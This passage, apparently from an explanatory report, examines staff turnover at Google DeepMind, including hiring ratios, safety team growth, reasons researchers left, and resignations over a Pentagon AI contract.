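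Zeki also found that Google DeepMind had hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. That is a large drop, but the laboratory was still growing. If it had hired 60 people in each quarter and lost 5 in the earlier one and 30 in the later one, the ratio would have fallen from 12 to 2, but the staff would still have grown by 30 in the later quarter. The 2023 ratio may also be too high, because Google announced the merger that quarter and Zeki may have counted people from Google Brain as new hires when they changed their employer's name on their profiles.

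According to Zeki, Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27 per cent a year, which would amount to roughly 50 per cent over 20 months. ASAT reported growth of about 90 per cent in slightly less time, up to August 2024. The safety team's share of the technical staff may therefore have risen after the merger, contrary to what the thinner evidence on the laboratory's total size had suggested. The comparison is rough because Zeki's rate is an average over several years and ASAT's figures cover only the first part of that period.

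### Why people left

Engineers told Nolan that some colleagues left in 2026 because they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others were tired, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Engineers also cited frustration that Google had fallen behind and the large sums competitors were offering. Google responded that employees regularly move between technology companies. None of these reasons is specific to safety research, but they could also apply to safety researchers.

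The publication rules may have driven some people away. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that Google DeepMind began to lose its recruiting advantage at about the time it tightened the rules. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence, but Carlini named the difficulty of publishing as a reason for leaving.

A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This explanation fits the merger best, and some evidence from outside the safety teams supports it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, some of them to Gemini. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left. No similar figures exist for the researchers on DeepMind's early safety papers.

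Objections to military work and doubts about safety often appear together, but they call for different remedies. Mayrhofer would not work for an army engaged in offensive warfare, no matter how reliable its AI was. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Kirsch objected that current models are "not robust enough" and that Google can hardly monitor them after delivery. Better models and trained military overseers might have addressed much of that complaint. Turner raised both kinds of objection.

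The effect of a resignation also depends on where the person goes. A safety researcher who moves to Anthropic may continue the same work on a different model, so the field loses little, but Google loses someone with inside knowledge of Gemini. Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no job when he published his essay in July.
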